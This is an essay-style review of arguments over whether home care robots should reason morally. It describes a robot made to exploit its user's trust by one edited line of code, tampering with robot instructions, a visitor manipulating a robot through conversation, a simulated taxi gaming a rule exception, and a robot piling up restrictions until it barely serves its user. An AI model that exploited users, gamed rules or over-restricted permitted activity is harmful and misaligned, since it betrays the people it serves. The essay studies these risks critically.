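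The objection about unclear requests uses a case much like Emma's, in which an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can say whether fetching it is a misuse of the robot. Formosa and Ryan answer that a human relative would usually bring the drink, out of respect for the person's autonomy, and that a robot able to weigh autonomy against harm could do the same. Both sides seem to overlook how little reasoning their answers require. If the right answer is nearly always yes, a robot that obeys competent adults about their own drinks will nearly always be right. Reasoning improves on this only if the exceptions matter and the robot can recognize them.

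Uncertainty about the right answer isn't a reason to prefer the simpler machine either. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. They offer this as a warning about machines that prevent misuse, yet the car does no moral reasoning. It applies a sensible rule in a situation its designers forgot, which is what Scheutz worries about.

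The most practical objection is that restricting a robot's setting can remove the need for it to reason about its conduct. In later work Robbins calls this "envelopment" and gives the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a box and so never has to avoid hitting anyone, as a humanoid robot at the sink would. Homes offer many such solutions. If somebody puts the bottle and a glass on the table beside Emma's chair each afternoon, her robot has no decision to make about whisky. Her daughter may dislike the arrangement, but she can raise that with her mother. But this approach doesn't work for a fall or a refused tablet, and families buy care robots largely to deal with those.

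Families also risk losing practice in moral judgement. If the robot always works out when Emma needs a visit, her daughter may stop noticing for herself. Formosa and Ryan reply that people will still have many other chances to exercise moral judgement. That is true, but those other chances wouldn't help Emma much.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that their makers claim can reason ethically. Weak reasons for building something don't show that selling it does harm, so their critique alone can't justify a ban. It better supports a rule about advertising. They argue that the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them, and a company profits from that belief. The ban would also be hard to apply now that a maker can instruct a general-purpose planner, in a single sentence, to balance a user's health against her wishes.

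### Agency, responsibility and reliability

People who oppose moral reasoning in robots often combine three complaints that need different answers: that a robot can't be a moral agent, that people will use it to escape blame, and that it will get things wrong.

Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, bases the complaint about agency on biology. Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland to trace morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals, which extends an animal's concern for its own body to its family. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys stopped cooperating when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work. A robot has no such starting point. It would feel no pain or worry if someone removed one of its wheels, let alone concern for anyone else.

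Followers of virtue ethics make a related objection. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that behaviour alone can't show why an agent acted, and that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons. The paper is about self-driving cars, but its points apply to any machine. They are good grounds for not praising or blaming a robot, but they don't show that it will choose badly. A robot that cares nothing for Emma could still call an ambulance when she stops breathing, and its indifference wouldn't make her any worse off.

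In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) is mainly concerned with responsibility. Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, not people who are owned. Bryson argues that people are responsible for what robots do because people design them and set their goals, directly or indirectly. In Bryson's view, calling a robot a moral agent is both false and an abdication of that responsibility. Automation already makes the responsibility easier to escape. For example, when a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologize or get the passengers a taxi.

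This objection applies more to how companies describe and sell robots than to what the software does. A robot can represent and weigh norms while its maker remains fully liable for the result. Formosa and Ryan draw a comparison with a dog owner, who may be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every move, and they think regulation can fill any remaining gaps. The regulation would have to be explicit, because a company whose robot has hurt someone would be tempted to argue that the robot made the decision.

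Bryson suggests treating the robot as an extension of its owner, with no goals except the owner's. This view is less help in deciding whom Emma's robot should serve, because its owner may be her daughter.

Better technology could answer only one of the three complaints, the one about reliability. Sharkey doubts that robots will soon understand social situations well enough to make consistently good moral decisions. Sharkey therefore wants to keep them out of roles that demand such decisions, such as a carer that must judge when to pass on personal information or stop an older person from doing something risky. In another paper, Sharkey accepts that trying to build ethical robots has some value, but considers it more responsible to avoid the situations that would require them.

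Sharkey's advice to keep robots out of roles that need moral judgement is good where a person can take over. But a robot that is alone with somebody overnight is already in such a role, because even without moral judgement it will either call the person's daughter or fail to. Following the advice in these homes would mean paying people to be there.

### One changed line of code

Better reasoning might even add to the danger. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a person playing a shell game against a swindler, helped by a robot called Walter that can see which cup hides the ball. They built a version with two Nao humanoids, one standing in for the human player and the other acting as its assistant.

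The arena had two large buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the assistant knew which was which. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. About once a second, the assistant worked out from the player's direction which button the player was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the player would always follow its advice.

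It scored each predicted position with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

where *d* is the distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a full unit of distance away scores almost 1. The assistant took the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line that determined whose score counted.

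| Version | Score it maximized | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The player's, with the sign reversed | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The competitive robot ignored the player's interests. The aggressive one gained nothing for itself and used the player's trust to make the player lose.

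The experiment doesn't show how people would respond, because the player was a machine that took every suggestion, and a human would probably stop listening after losing a few times. The robot turned against the player only because the researchers edited it. But the experiment does show that a forecast of what someone will do and a measure of what is good for her, which a robot can use to help her, work just as well for exploiting her.

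Vanderelst and Winfield infer that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. They are right, but leaving out the ethical reasoning would not remove the abilities that an unethical robot could use. To be good company, a companion robot learns which suggestions its user accepts. If it knows that Emma says yes to most things at six o'clock, its maker could use that to get her to ring a friend or to sell her whisky.

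Whoever can change the line therefore has control. In a commercial robot, that is normally the maker, through a software update. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. It also wouldn't stop a maker from changing the rules on the server, and it would disable every robot whose maker went out of business, as happened to Moxie. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent such misuse and that legislation has to.

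Changing a language model's instructions can have much the same effect as the changed line in the Nao. When Sermanet and colleagues instructed a model to treat good as bad, its agreement with human judgements fell sharply, but adding a written constitution restored most of it. A separate set of rules can give some protection that the Nao lacked, as long as whoever tampers with the instructions can't also delete the rules.

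### Disagreement about what is right

Even a tamper-proof robot would need some morality to reason with, and people don't agree on one. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner raise this problem about their own work in *A Metaethical Reflection*. They are developing robots that might deceive a person for that person's benefit, while playing a board game with a child or teaching an older adult to sort pills into an organizer. To find out when deception might be acceptable, they surveyed ethics experts and members of the public about similar situations between humans.

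Their example of disagreement is parenting. Some parents are strict and others lenient, so there may be no single right way for a robot to teach a child to share. A rule that suited most families could still be wrong for a particular child. To treat someone well, the robot might need a detailed profile of that person and some idea of their mood, and it would have to keep learning because values change over time. But Borenstein and colleagues expect a robot's behaviour to become less predictable as its reasoning becomes more advanced, and it may behave differently among a wide variety of people than in a laboratory.

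Formosa and Ryan reply that people make moral decisions every day without waiting for agreement, and that they agree on a great deal anyway. This reply overlooks scale. A father with odd views on sharing affects his own children, but a company with odd views could put them into a hundred thousand homes. Disagreement is therefore a strong objection to building one answer into every robot, but a much weaker objection to a robot that reasons from values its household has chosen. The objection applies equally to simple robots, since a fixed rule about sharing also favours one view.

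Borenstein and colleagues conclude that it may be justifiable to program robots to follow laws and professional codes, but that releasing one that tries to reason as a human does raises too many concerns for now. This cautious position is attractive in many ways, but it leaves most domestic questions open. For example, the law generally permits an adult to drink at home, and no professional code applies to a robot that Emma's daughter bought in a shop.

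### A year of evenings

So far the question has been whether a robot can choose well on one occasion. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that research on people and robots has focused too much on short encounters between one person and one machine, which can't show what would happen over months of living together.

In one example, a robot attendant works in a centre for older people. One resident has begun to talk to it at length, and her mood has improved. She relies on it to remember what she tells it, while the staff rely on it to report signs of distress. She has also been bringing in sugary food that her family and medical staff asked the centre to keep from her. Other residents want more time with the robot. One evening she asks it to stay late and discuss her treatment in confidence, because she feels only the robot will listen.

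A robot could answer that request well and still do harm over time, because if it is kind and discreet every evening, she may end up confiding in nobody else. Arnold and Scheutz think it may be better for the robot to explain the limits of its confidentiality, even if that disappoints her. They want researchers to follow people for longer and to record how those people treat one another afterwards, as well as how much they like the robot.

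The same complaint applies to much of the argument about Emma's whisky. Whether to bring one drink is a small question, but a robot that brings three a night for a year contributes to a pattern of drinking that isn't visible in any single decision. A program that scores each action separately will never detect that pattern. To detect it, the robot would have to remember what Emma drinks, which is the record she has most reason not to want. Longer-term ethical reasoning therefore reduces privacy in a way that short experiments don't reveal.

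### When the planner can talk about ethics

Scheutz wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (December 2017) that no cognitive architecture (a general design for a machine's mental abilities) had even rudimentary moral competence. Sharkey similarly wrote that year that the only examples were programmed behaviours, such as keeping another robot out of a hole. Bertram Malle and Scheutz had suggested that robots might have to grow up among people to learn enough norms.

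Language models took a shortcut by learning from text. They can discuss Emma's case fluently, bring up her autonomy and the health of her liver without prompting, and adjust their answers when she mentions the fruit cake. In tests by Sermanet and colleagues, they agreed with people more than 80% of the time about whether an instruction was undesirable. This refutes the claim that machines can handle only the situations someone programmed, but it does not show that a robot will do what its planner would identify as right.

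The evidence from 2026 is discouraging on that point, at least for small planners. In RobotValues, planners that could name the value behind an action still mostly failed to put that value first when it went against their default preference, even though they only had to pick from a list. In the Robocurve trials, larger models controlled real arms and rarely refused dangerous orders explicitly. Refusal counts can't show that a model acted against its own stated judgement, because they don't record what the model would have said about the order. Still, the two tests together make it unsafe to infer how a robot will act from what it says.

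A maker could directly measure how often a robot does what its planner says a robot ought to do. It would show the planner a scene, ask what a robot ought to do, and later put the robot in the same scene without mentioning ethics. This measure would be especially useful when the right action is slow or contrary to an order, and general scores for moral knowledge would not provide it.

The fluency of language models also weakens the argument that robots should reason explicitly so that they can explain their decisions. The Andersons' robot reports the scores and principle that produced its decision, but a language model can write an equally clear explanation that had no part in the decision. Emma would find it hard to tell the difference, and she might well prefer the language model's explanation because it is better written.

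### Reasoning, acting and rewriting the rules

Much of the dispute is easier to handle if a robot may reason about its conduct without automatically being allowed to act on its conclusions or change the rules it started with.

Reasoning alone carries modest risks. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a shift in research from machines that decide to machines that advise. One proposed adviser would be impartial and consistent but would work from the user's own values, helping her reconcile her principles with her judgements about particular cases. Emma might welcome that when she is wondering whether to cut down, but not every time she asks for a glass. A robot that knows her well can also pressure her while appearing only to think aloud. It should give such advice when she asks for it, or once unprompted if there is something she doesn't know.

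A home robot should also reason enough to recognize when its rules don't fit the situation. In most cases it can then describe the problem to someone and wait, so it doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

A robot needs a much better justification for acting on its own conclusions than for reaching them. Scheutz stipulates that the painkiller is harmless, but a real robot would only believe this, and it might be mistaken if its patient were Emma, who drinks. Formosa and Ryan's conditions, that something important is at stake and that no suitable person can decide in time, are a reasonable start. At home, it would be sensible to require also that the action be easy to undo. Restricting the user should meet a higher standard than summoning help, because an unnecessary locked door could do Emma much more harm than the embarrassment of an unnecessary call to her daughter. A robot might thus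 conclude that Emma should not have a third whisky and tell her so, but still bring it.

A robot that rewrites its own rules is a different case, because one mistake then affects every later decision. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots includes a module that can tighten the robot's constraints based on the results of its actions, but never loosen them. This is a sound precaution for a weapon, since a stricter robot fires less. It would work badly for Emma, whose robot could add a restriction after each bad evening and never remove one, until it fetched her very little. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a comparable driverless car, which stops letting people take the wheel at night after too many accidents. Those people can still get home, but someone who depends on a robot for her meals has no other way to get them.

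Letting the robot loosen its own rules is no safer. Alcaraz's simulated taxi couldn't edit its speed limit, but it learned to wait until evening because the limit had an exception then. A robot has to adapt in some ways, such as learning that Emma now gets up at nine. It can store that information without changing the rules about when to override her or whom to tell. It could propose changes to those rules in plain words and keep the old version until a person with the authority to accept the changes does so.

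Robots that understand ordinary speech need this separation more than older robots did. Briggs and Scheutz's Nao robot walked off a ledge because someone promised to catch it, but that promise affected only one command. If Emma's robot could revise its rules because of a conversation, a visitor could change what it did for her every evening from then on by telling it that her doctor had changed his advice.
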